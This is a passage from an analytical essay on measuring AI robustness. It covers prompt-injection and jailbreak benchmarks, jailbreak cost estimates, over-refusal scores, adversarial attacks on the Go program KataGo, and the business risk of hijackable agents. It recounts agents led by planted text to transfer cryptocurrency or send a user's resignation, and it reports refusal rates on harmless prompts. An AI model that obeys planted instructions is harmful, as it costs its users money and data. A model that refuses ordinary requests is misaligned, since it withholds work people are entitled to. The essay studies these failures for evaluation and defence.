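| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-4o with a warning against planted instructions | 17% | 0% | 87% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o both have a perfect attack success rate of zero, but the two agents behaved very differently. GPT-4o mostly stayed on task and did what its user wanted. GPT-4o-mini followed the attacker more than half the time, never completed the attacker's task, and usually failed its user's task as well. The agents also ran in different software, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to the models alone.

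The conference abstract of *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence". This protection shrinks as agents improve. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that divert the agent multiplied by the share of diverted agents that finish the attacker's task. For o1, that is 86% times about 19%, or 17%. If a later model were just as easy to divert but finished the attacker's task 90% of the time once diverted, the rate would be 77%, more than four times as high, even if the developer had not weakened any defence.

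An evaluator can count every diversion as a successful attack, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does with WASP. This cautious approach keeps an agent from scoring well just because it is too clumsy to finish the attack. But it treats briefly clicking on the wrong link the same as deleting a customer's project, and it relies on an AI judge.

Evaluators can also separately measure how well an agent performs the attacker's tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also gives agents these tasks as ordinary user requests. An attack success rate of 15% is alarming if the agent can do only 20% of the tasks when asked directly, but it means the agent resisted most attacks if it can do all of them. The method works less well for tasks that the agent refuses when asked directly, because evaluators must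 then separate refusals from inability again.

### Jailbroken answers can be wrong

Many tests count a jailbreak as successful if the model stops refusing, even if its answer is useless. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when a jailbreak gets past their refusals.

It is hard to mark answers to truly dangerous questions, and a model that normally refuses them has no ordinary score to compare with. So Nikolić and colleagues took questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them. They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak. If *B* is the accuracy of the original model and *J* is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak, the *jailbreak tax* is

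(*B* − *J*) / *B*.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging jailbreak cut its accuracy to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so the refusal training itself had not removed the skill.

In a more realistic test, Nikolić and colleagues reworded harmless mathematics problems so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards would make it refuse them. Two jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. The baseline was the same kind of problems reworded with strange but harmless subjects, so the unusual wording is unlikely to explain the drop.

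The jailbreak tax did not consistently rise or fall with a jailbreak's success rate. It was no higher on harder mathematics problems, and it also occurred in the largest Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters.

Earlier evidence was mixed. According to Nikolić and colleagues, jailbreaks lowered models' scores on ordinary knowledge questions in the StrongREJECT benchmark study, but caused little loss in the study for AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, which tested only one jailbreak. All four models in *The Jailbreak Tax* came out in 2024, so its percentages may not apply to current models. Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to give researchers access to models without refusal training, so that the loss could be measured directly on harmful tasks.

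The tax can change which jailbreak is more dangerous. Suppose the original model is 90% accurate. A jailbreak that works 95% of the time with a 90% tax produces correct answers to about 9% of questions. One that works only 20% of the time but has no tax produces correct answers to 18%. A test that counted only refusals would rank the first jailbreak as almost five times as serious. The second is probably more dangerous by an even wider margin than the difference in correct answers, because an attacker can see a refusal and try again, but may not be able to tell that an answer is wrong.

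### Are stronger models more robust?

If more capable models were reliably harder to attack, a buyer could use a capability score as a rough guide to security. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely safety benchmarks in general follow capability. The researchers combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score for each model and calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. Scores on fixed sets of adversarial questions rose with capability, which makes sense because such questions are partly just hard questions. Resistance to attacks tailored to the model followed capability much less closely.

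In AgentDojo, by contrast, the more capable models were generally easier to attack. Across its ten models, the rank correlation between benign utility and attack success rate is about 0.79. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that this was because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the attack had diverted them. But Claude 3 Opus was nearly as capable as GPT-4o and much harder to attack, so even among these models, capability alone didn't determine how easy a model was to attack.

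In the two competitions, the relationship was weak and ran in the opposite direction. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that more capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but with so many exceptions that there was little consistent pattern. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. More reasoning time made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly less vulnerable and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

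Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success rates and scores on the science test GPQA Diamond, which was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong tendency for higher-scoring models to be more robust, or a weak tendency for them to be less robust.

Dziemian and colleagues' results suggest that the developer matters more than the model's capability. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the attack success rate fell from 1.3% for the smallest model, Haiku, to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, and attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Both rates are several times higher than Haiku's. The researchers attribute most of the differences to how each developer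 trains its models.

A newer model from the same developer may be much more robust. In a rerun of 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model, because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. The lower rate may still reflect a real improvement, since attacks from the competition often worked on models other than the one they had first succeeded against. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

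All 13 models in the competition came out before 2026, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off. The rates are therefore a better guide to how much developers differ than to how secure any current product is.

### Comparing developers by the cost of an attack

Developers publish their own results on jailbreaks and prompt injection, but these are hard to compare. Evtimov and colleagues complained that many of the benchmarks used in system cards are private. FAR.AI objected in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that developers usually compare a new model with their previous one. From Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 on planted instructions, for instance, a buyer can learn that the new model is about as secure as the old one, but not whether a competitor's model would be safer.

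In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same jailbreaks against four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a *universal jailbreak*, which it defines as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as cybersecurity or biology. This measure suits the way attackers learn better than a success rate per attempt, which treats each attempt as independent, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can keep using it until the developer blocks it.

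| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably more than $14,000 |

The cost depends on the model and the attacker's tools. If each candidate attack costs *c* to test and a share *p* of candidates are universal jailbreaks, an attacker who picks candidates at random will spend about *c*/*p* on average to find one. Better tools can lower *c*, and more skill can raise *p*. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own automated toolkit. It found that, for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, so a skilled attacker might pay much less than the table suggests.

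The $14,000 for the two strongest models is only an estimated lower limit, because FAR.AI found no attack that worked on them. FAR.AI also held back some attacks and says that passing does not certify a model as secure. The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June is a good reason to take that warning seriously. Still, the gap between $58 and $14,000 is so wide that moderate errors in the estimates would not change how Grok 4.5 ranks against the two strongest models.

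A developer could get a perfect result on this test by making its model refuse everything. Fable 5 did well, but its classifiers have also blocked many harmless science questions. A buyer needs a separate measure of how much harmless work the safeguards block, because how hard a model is to jailbreak doesn't show this.

### Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones

Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a benchmark, FORTRESS, that provides both numbers. Experts wrote more than 1,000 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For example, a prompt that asks for a plan to commit a crime might be paired with one that asks for a historical account of a crime.

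For each harmful prompt, experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains information that would help someone do harm. Three AI judges answer each question by majority vote. The *average risk score* is the average percentage of questions answered yes. This is more informative than recording whether the model refused, because a vague answer scores lower than a detailed one. The *over-refusal score* is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

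| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 version) | 61.7 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

Scale AI ranks models by risk score alone and shows the over-refusal score next to it. A model that refused everything would therefore come first, with a risk score of 0 and an over-refusal score of 100%. Pairing the prompts lets readers who check both scores see the blanket refusal, but penalising it requires their judgement or a rule that combines the two scores.

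The risk scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 have overlapping margins of error, and Scale AI gives the two models the same rank, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused almost three times as many harmless prompts as o3. A customer choosing between them would probably do better with o3.

The table also shows that a model can have a lower risk score without refusing more harmless prompts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused about the same small share of harmless prompts, but Gemini's risk score was two and a half times as high. Risk scores have not fallen to zero in more recent models. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning scores 20.5 and Meta's Muse Spark scores 20.2, both higher than o3.

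## Does failing under attack show a missing ability?

An attack success rate measures how often attacks work, but not whether the failures should count against the system's skill. On the *changed-task view*, an attack replaces the task with a different one, so if a planted instruction diverts an agent from writing a patch, the failure shows nothing about how well the agent programs. On the *shallow-skill view*, the attack exposes an existing weakness, because the system scored well on average by using a method that works on ordinary test items, and the attacker found items where the method fails.

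The two views predict different results when the system gets the same kind of input without an attacker. If it still fails, the attacker has found a gap in its skill. If it succeeds, the changed-task view is more plausible.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

The board game Go gives the clearest evidence, because Go programs are far better than people. KataGo is the strongest publicly available program. In July 2026 it lost a three-game match 2–1 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, but Shin had a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with that handicap. Before the match he had called it "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

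In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat that year's version of KataGo, a Go program that had learned by playing against itself. The attacker trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose likely replies it could look up, and used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo used ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

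The attacker is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, concedes that the test was imperfect because the attacker was choosing its moves as if Wang were KataGo, but other novices also beat it on a public Go server. KataGo misjudges the safety of stones that form a large ring, and the attacker defeats it by exploiting this one blind spot. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the ring was captured.

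People can exploit the blind spot too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. In one of those wins, the bot started with nine extra stones. The world's best player, using ordinary play, needed a two-stone head start to beat a later version of KataGo.

### Is it an attack or a gap in the skill?

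A defender of the changed-task view can object that the attacker had a kind of practice that no human opponent gets. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the research, one reader imagined someone querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him, and thought it was borderline whether that person would really have beaten Carlsen. This is a good reason not to credit the attacker with skill at Go, but it doesn't excuse KataGo's loss, because the attacker played legal moves on an ordinary board.

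David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested in the same comments that its network miscounts *liberties*, the empty points next to a group of stones, which the group needs to stay on the board. He thinks the network counts them by passing partial totals from stone to stone. This works when the stones branch like a tree, but in a ring the totals can go round and get counted more than once. When he edited positions to break the ring and left the other tactical features alone, the misjudgement went away. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation, and estimated that large rings of the relevant kind arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Training would therefore have given the network few examples from which to learn a better method.

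This supports the shallow-skill view, because the misjudgement can happen without an attacker. Wu set up such positions by hand for three other Go programs, and all three badly misjudged them. But the gap is narrow, because KataGo lacks one component of Go skill and has nearly all the others at a level no human can match.

An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues fits the changed-task view better. It got KataGo, playing without search, to end the game too soon and lose under the scoring rules that computers use. Human players would normally agree that the attacker's stranded stones were dead and remove them before counting. After a simple restriction on when KataGo could pass, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. The ring attack has been much harder to stop.

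### What the defences achieved

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had started a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness.

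| Program | Win rate of an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% at 4,096 search steps |
| KataGo, May 2024, after practice on rings | 75% at 4,096 steps, 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 59% at 4,096 steps, 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 steps |

The two training defences worked well against attacks the program had already faced. Training KataGo on rings stopped the original attacker, and the program trained over nine rounds lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier attackers. Neither defence held up against a new attacker, even though training the attacker took much less computing than training the defender. More search helped against some attackers. One attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 search steps to 4% at 4,096.

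The new attacks mostly used rings of a slightly different size or shape. Tseng and colleagues note that people find all of these versions easy to defend against. If KataGo had learned the general rule, it should have been able to defend against them too. The vision transformer's losses are evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that blames the type of network, but not the part about rare positions. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never explore the positions it evaluates wrongly.

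### What "superhuman" still means

A program's average strength is its mean chance of beating the opponents it usually meets, and its worst-case strength is its lowest chance of beating any opponent it might meet. For KataGo in 2022, the average against strong humans playing normally was close to 100%, while the worst case was at most about 3%. The worst case could be lower if someone trained a better attacker.

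Rare attackers barely affect an average win rate. If one opponent in 1,000 uses the ring attack and always wins, KataGo's win rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The two measures can also rank programs in opposite orders. At 4,096 search steps, the undefended KataGo beat the version defended by nine rounds of training in 66% of games, so it was stronger in ordinary play. But the undefended version lost 97% of games to the attacker trained against it, while the defended version lost 59%.

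*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* treats the worst case as decisive. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, who co-wrote both papers, said his team had started to say "typically superhuman", and Wu said that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Their wording fits the results better. KataGo is strong on average, and Shin's match is recent evidence of this, but some humans could beat the versions that researchers tested up to May 2024.

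Tseng and colleagues also define a stricter standard, which they call *human-robust*. It involves a hypothetical all-knowing observer who can hand any of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill, without telling the person what happens next. The program is human-robust if there is no point at which that person would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. None of the defended programs was human-robust, because an amateur can avoid the losing blunders virtually every time.

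### Irrelevant sentences in reading tests

The changed-task view starts out stronger for reading a document than for Go, where an opponent who looks for weaknesses is a normal part of the contest. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested systems that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They gave each paragraph one extra sentence that resembled the question but neither answered it nor contradicted the right answer. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The answer was John Elway, but after the researchers added a sentence about Jeff Dean's jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a system answered Jeff Dean.

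The average F1 score of 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4, while the human score fell from 92.6 to 79.5. F1 measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. This version of the test added whichever of up to five sentences lowered the score most, so it also picked up ordinary human slips. With one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, so the extra sentence lowered their score by about three points, compared with about 29 for the systems.

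The human scores matter because they show that the added sentence did not change the correct answer. Jia and Liang considered a test valid only if a person reading the altered paragraph would still judge the original answer correct. They also tried adding strings of gibberish, which cut the average score of four systems to 6.7. That result is weaker evidence about reading ability, since real paragraphs don't contain such strings.

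Those systems are long obsolete, but much stronger models have had similar trouble. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distracting material to 11 existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 without it, 70.8 with an unrelated document and 48.0 with text written to resemble the task. On two tests that require combining facts from several documents, the look-alike text had very different effects on two models with similar clean scores:

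| Model | MultihopRAG, clean | With look-alike text | Musique, clean | With look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 33.0 | 87.3 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 72.4 | 85.0 | 64.3 |

Gemini's clean scores are a little higher, but a company that wants to search a messy archive would probably do better with gpt-oss. Gemini's losses also depended on the task. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell only from 87.7 to 83.2.

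These results are somewhat weaker evidence of shallow skill than Jia and Liang's. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped with the answer, but that doesn't show that people would find the remaining ones easy to ignore. The models date from around mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

Longer reasoning doesn't clearly solve this problem. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as models reasoned longer about the noisy versions, though models may also write more when a question is hard. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models trained to reason about images mentioned irrelevant details more often than the models they were built from, especially in wrong answers.

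### Whose instructions to follow

Prompt injection resembles these tests, except that the added text is an instruction that someone put there on purpose. Does the skill of handling email include telling a user's instruction apart from text in a document, or is that a separate matter of security?

Some robustness to attack is clearly part of the skill being tested. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an email thread in which a manager tells a colleague, "Please send the signed contract to the client today." An agent that sends the contract has misread the thread, although nobody attacked it. A human assistant who kept doing this would be bad at the job. If an outsider then hijacks the agent with an equally plain request, they are exploiting a weakness that ordinary email would also have revealed.

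Other injections fit the changed-task view better. An attacker might refine a message over thousands of trials against a copy of the model until it triggers a quirk that no normal email would. An agent could handle years of real mail without a mistake and still fail on that message.

A company can also improve security without improving the agent's skill. If every payment needs a person's approval, a hijacked agent may still misread the message, but no money leaves the account. The whole system's attack success rate falls, while the agent is only as good at email as before. To measure this skill, an evaluator could put harmless instructions meant for other people into an ordinary email test and count how often the agent acts on them.

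*GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training models against an automated attacker made them more resistant to injections on held-out tests. This makes resistance look like other learned skills, but it doesn't settle whether resistance is part of the skill of handling email, since developers can train models for security too. The Go results also suggest a harder test, which is to train a new attacker against the finished model.

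### The comparison with fraud victims

Defenders of the changed-task view can compare models to people. Most employers would think an accountant who paid a convincing fake invoice was competent but had made a mistake. They would judge the mistake more harshly if the accountant's job was to check invoices and the fake was obvious. The comparison therefore supports excusing some failures, but it is a poor guide to how much damage they will do.

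Copies of a model share its weaknesses. Suppose a fake invoice has a 2% chance of fooling any given clerk. If 1,000 clerks each receive it and decide independently, about 20 will pay. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one agent receive it instead, with a 2% chance that it fools all of them and a 98% chance that it fools none. The expected number of payments is still 20, but there is now a 2% chance of 1,000 payments. This is the extreme case, because real copies don't behave identically every time. But even Go programs from different developers shared the ring weakness.

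An attacker can also easily practise against a model. The program that beat KataGo trained against a frozen copy of it. A fraudster has no copy of an accountant on which to test a million versions of a story, and a real accountant would get suspicious after a few attempts.

People can learn from an attack, although some fall for the same fraud twice. Tseng and colleagues say it is easy to teach novices to defend against the ring attack, but KataGo remained exploitable after more than a year of training on ring positions. A model with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from a loss until its developer retrains it. One advantage of retraining over warning staff is that the developer can then update every copy at once.

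These differences make a model's vulnerability more dangerous than a person's without making the model worse at accounts, so an evaluator can excuse a failure when scoring capability and still treat it as a serious security problem.

### When a failure should count

Both views are right about some failures. Evaluators can separate the cases by counting a failure against an ability when the input that triggered it is one the claimed task ordinarily includes. This test requires a clear statement of the task, whereas the conditional account of capability requires determining whether the system was trying to do the task.

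| Claim about the system | Input that caused the failure | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Plays Go well | A ladder, a common pattern | Yes |
| Usually beats top professionals | A large ring that an attacker set up | No |
| Can beat any human | The same ring | Yes |
| Answers questions about documents | A related but irrelevant sentence | Yes |
| Answers questions about documents | Gibberish found by computer search | No |
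| Handles email from strangers | A plain request that its user didn't make | Yes |

The ladder is a real case of a weakness that appeared without an attacker. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often mishandled ladders, which novices learn early.

Evaluators can apply the test by sampling real inputs before they see any results. They should also check, as Jia and Liang did, that a person with ordinary skill at the task handles the disputed input correctly. If competent people fail too, the input may be too hard or too ambiguous to show that the system lacks an ordinary skill.

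An uncommon input can still be one that a job ordinarily involves. If one email in 1,000 contains a request that an agent might wrongly obey, an agent that reads 200 emails a day will see one about every five days. Most employers would expect an assistant to handle requests that frequent. An input that appears once in a million emails is harder to call part of the job, though it may still matter a great deal for security.

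A developer could try to excuse the failure by describing the task narrowly, for example as handling email from trusted colleagues, but could then no longer claim that the agent can handle a public inbox. If attackers start to target agents more often, planted instructions will become a normal part of a public inbox, and coping with the common kinds will become part of handling email, as ignoring spam already is for people.

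## Does weak robustness limit commercial value?

A company deciding whether to let an agent handle its public inbox has to estimate how much hijackings would cost, whether or not being hijacked means the agent lacks skill. Some security researchers think the cost is too high for many jobs. If they are right, a capability score overstates an agent's value to a business.

### The argument and its authors

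In full, the argument runs:

1. Much valuable work requires an agent to read material that strangers can write, such as emails, web pages, invoices and bug reports.
2. Some of those strangers will attack it.
3. Some attacks will succeed, because nobody knows how to stop them all.
4. The losses fall on the firm that deployed the agent.
5. If the expected losses exceed the value of the work, the firm can't sensibly give the agent that work, however capable it is.

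Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier come closest to this general form in *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025). They argue that an agent has to read untrusted sources to be useful, so the access that gives it a competitive advantage also exposes it to attack. In their view, an agent can have any two of speed, intelligence and security, but not all three. An agent that checks everything is slow, and one that is both fast and secure can do only a few things.

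Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* doesn't conclude that agents are worthless. In its example of a drive-through restaurant, the sensible choice is to give up intelligence by training the agent narrowly on food orders and having it pass everything else to a manager. The claim that a firm can have only two of speed, intelligence and security is also too simple. Security comes in degrees, as the wide gaps between developers' attack success rates show, and plenty of office work can wait a few minutes for a check.

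Simon Willison (2025) argues more narrowly in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. He advises users never to combine the three. A firm can follow this advice and still use agents that each lack at least one of these abilities. But the rule covers only data theft. An agent that reads untrusted content and can spend money can cause a loss even without access to private data.

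The US government's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (NIST, 2026) put the argument more cautiously, warning that security problems may make agents less useful and hold back their adoption. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that security concerns are a barrier to adoption. This is modest evidence, because people who answer a request about agent security are more likely than most to think it matters.

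The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about agents that aren't under attack. *New Paper*, which they wrote with Rabanser, describes tests of 14 models released over 18 months. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and introduced technical faults. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but reliability improved only modestly, and the scores for giving the same result on repeated runs ranged from 30% to 75%. They suggest that the gap between accuracy and reliability may help explain why agents' economic effects have been gradual despite their benchmark scores. The finding supports the idea that an average score is a poor measure of commercial value, but it isn't evidence about attacks, because a perfectly consistent agent could still obey planted instructions every time.

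The step about who pays has some legal support. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 ruling that held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and concerned a chatbot's mistake, so it doesn't settle how a court would divide the losses from an attack.

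### When an agent is worth using

A simple model shows how much robustness a firm needs. Let *r* be the share of tasks the agent refuses, *u* the value of a completed task after running costs, *q* the share of tasks that come under attack, *s* the attack success rate and *L* the loss from a successful attack. The net value per task is

(1 − *r*)*u* − *qsL*.

The agent is worth using when this is positive, which means when *s* is below (1 − *r*)*u*/(*qL*).

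These numbers are illustrative. Suppose a completed task is worth $2 and the agent refuses 5% of tasks, so it earns $1.90 per task on average before any losses. The table gives the attack success rate at which the agent stops being worth using.

| Loss from a successful attack | One task in 1,000 under attack | One task in 50 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Worth using at any rate | Worth using at any rate |
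| $5,000 | 38% | 1.9% |
| $500,000 | 0.38% | 0.019% |

In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, the lowest attack success rate was 0.5%, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.5%. Under the assumptions in the $5,000 row, two agents with these rates would earn about $1.88 and $1.48 per task if attackers targeted one task in 1,000. A buyer might reasonably prefer the less secure agent if it were better at the work. If attackers targeted one task in 50, the first agent would earn $1.40 per task and the second would lose $6.60. The second agent would lose money even with a perfect capability score, because a completed task is worth only $2.

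However, the share of tasks under attack won't stay fixed. Attackers look for profitable targets, so a pilot project may attract almost no attacks and a successful product may attract many. In the same example, the less secure agent starts to lose money when about one task in 220 is attacked, and the more secure one when about one in 13 is.

The model also uses averages, which suit a firm whose losses are small and independent. But if one message can hijack every copy of an agent on the same day, a firm with small reserves may be right to turn down work that is profitable on average.

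Finally, *L* includes only the firm's own losses. A prompt injection usually hurts the user or the firm that deployed the agent, but a jailbreak usually hurts someone else, so a firm could ignore jailbreaks and still make money, though the model's developer may not be able to. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak is the clearest case so far of weak robustness taking a very capable model out of use, although the US government forced it and customers had no say.

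### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

Two official statements in December 2025 suggested that no reliable defence is coming. If one were, the argument would be much weaker.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with an older attack on websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data. Programmers can prevent this completely because a database can treat commands and data differently. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so he thinks developers may never fully stop prompt injection. He advises firms to reduce its likelihood and impact, and writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

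The other came from OpenAI, which sells agents. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns the company's web browser, which has an agent mode. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses. In one demonstration, the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent, but wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

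These statements establish that *s* will probably stay above zero, but not that it will stay above the level at which an agent stops paying for itself, which ranges from 0.019% to more than 38% in the table. OpenAI's comparison with scams supports this more relaxed reading, since people do business online despite fraud. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that firms can train people to recognise scams, while only the developer can fix a model, and that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. It concludes that agents are hard to justify for sensitive tasks such as banking. The objection about responsibility is fair, but whether a bank should use an agent depends on the amounts at stake and the checks around the agent.

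The history of SQL injection also provides evidence for both sides. David C recalls that attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already central to many websites but few sites were protected. He warns that generative AI could bring a similar wave of breaches. But the same history shows that a badly secured technology can spread through the economy for a decade before most of its users fix it.

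The research firm Gartner recommended in late 2025 that businesses block AI browsers for the time being. Only some of its reasons concerned attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, they included prompt injection and stolen passwords, but also agents that book the wrong flights and employees who get the browser to do their security training for them. Javvad Malik of the security company KnowBe4 replied that blanket bans seldom last and that firms should assess each service separately. Gartner's recommendation shows what an influential adviser thinks, but not how many companies followed it.

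### What attacks have cost so far

In September 2025, the Economist quoted Willison as saying that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". In the same passage, reproduced in *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025), he predicted that an expensive theft was only a matter of time. The article gave a mild example of real harm, in which the delivery company DPD turned off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers got it to swear.

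Larger losses followed in 2026, when an attacker used a post on X to get two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency out of a wallet linked to Grok. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, puts the value at $150,000–200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that about 80% of the money came back, which would leave a loss of perhaps $30,000–40,000. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI, which makes Grok, administered the wallet.

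In a more expensive case in February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde received a plea for a small donation on social media and gave away its entire holding of one cryptocurrency, nominally worth $441,000. This may not have been an attack, and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) classes it as a malfunction. The distinction matters little to a firm estimating what strangers' messages might cost, because in both incidents an agent could send a large sum without anyone's approval, by a payment method that is hard to reverse.

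Attackers have also tried to steal small amounts. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden instructions for agents to pay a few dollars. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, four of the 26 models Zscaler tested in a controlled environment paid. The attacker's real wallet had received some money, but no payments of the requested amount, so there is no sign that the trick had worked on anyone's agent. Zscaler suspects the sums were small to stay within agents' spending limits. If so, the limits were already restricting how much attackers could steal at once, because a thief would need tens of thousands of successes to match the Grok theft.

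Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows how people can make an agent lose money without technical tricks. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent found suppliers and handled unusual requests well. But staff talked it into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The shop lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the agent.

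In a second phase, newer models, better tools and stricter procedures made most weeks profitable. But staff could still talk the agent into bad ideas. When the Wall Street Journal tried a version in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away goods, and it lost hundreds of dollars. Anthropic's staff and the reporters were partly trying to make the agent fail, so *q* was far higher than in an ordinary shop. The losses were small because the agent controlled very little money.

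These sums are tiny next to what businesses spend on AI. Firms may be hiding larger losses, and attackers may not yet have had much to steal. But so far there is better evidence that exposed agents can lose money than that such losses make them uneconomic.

### Why firms buy agents anyway

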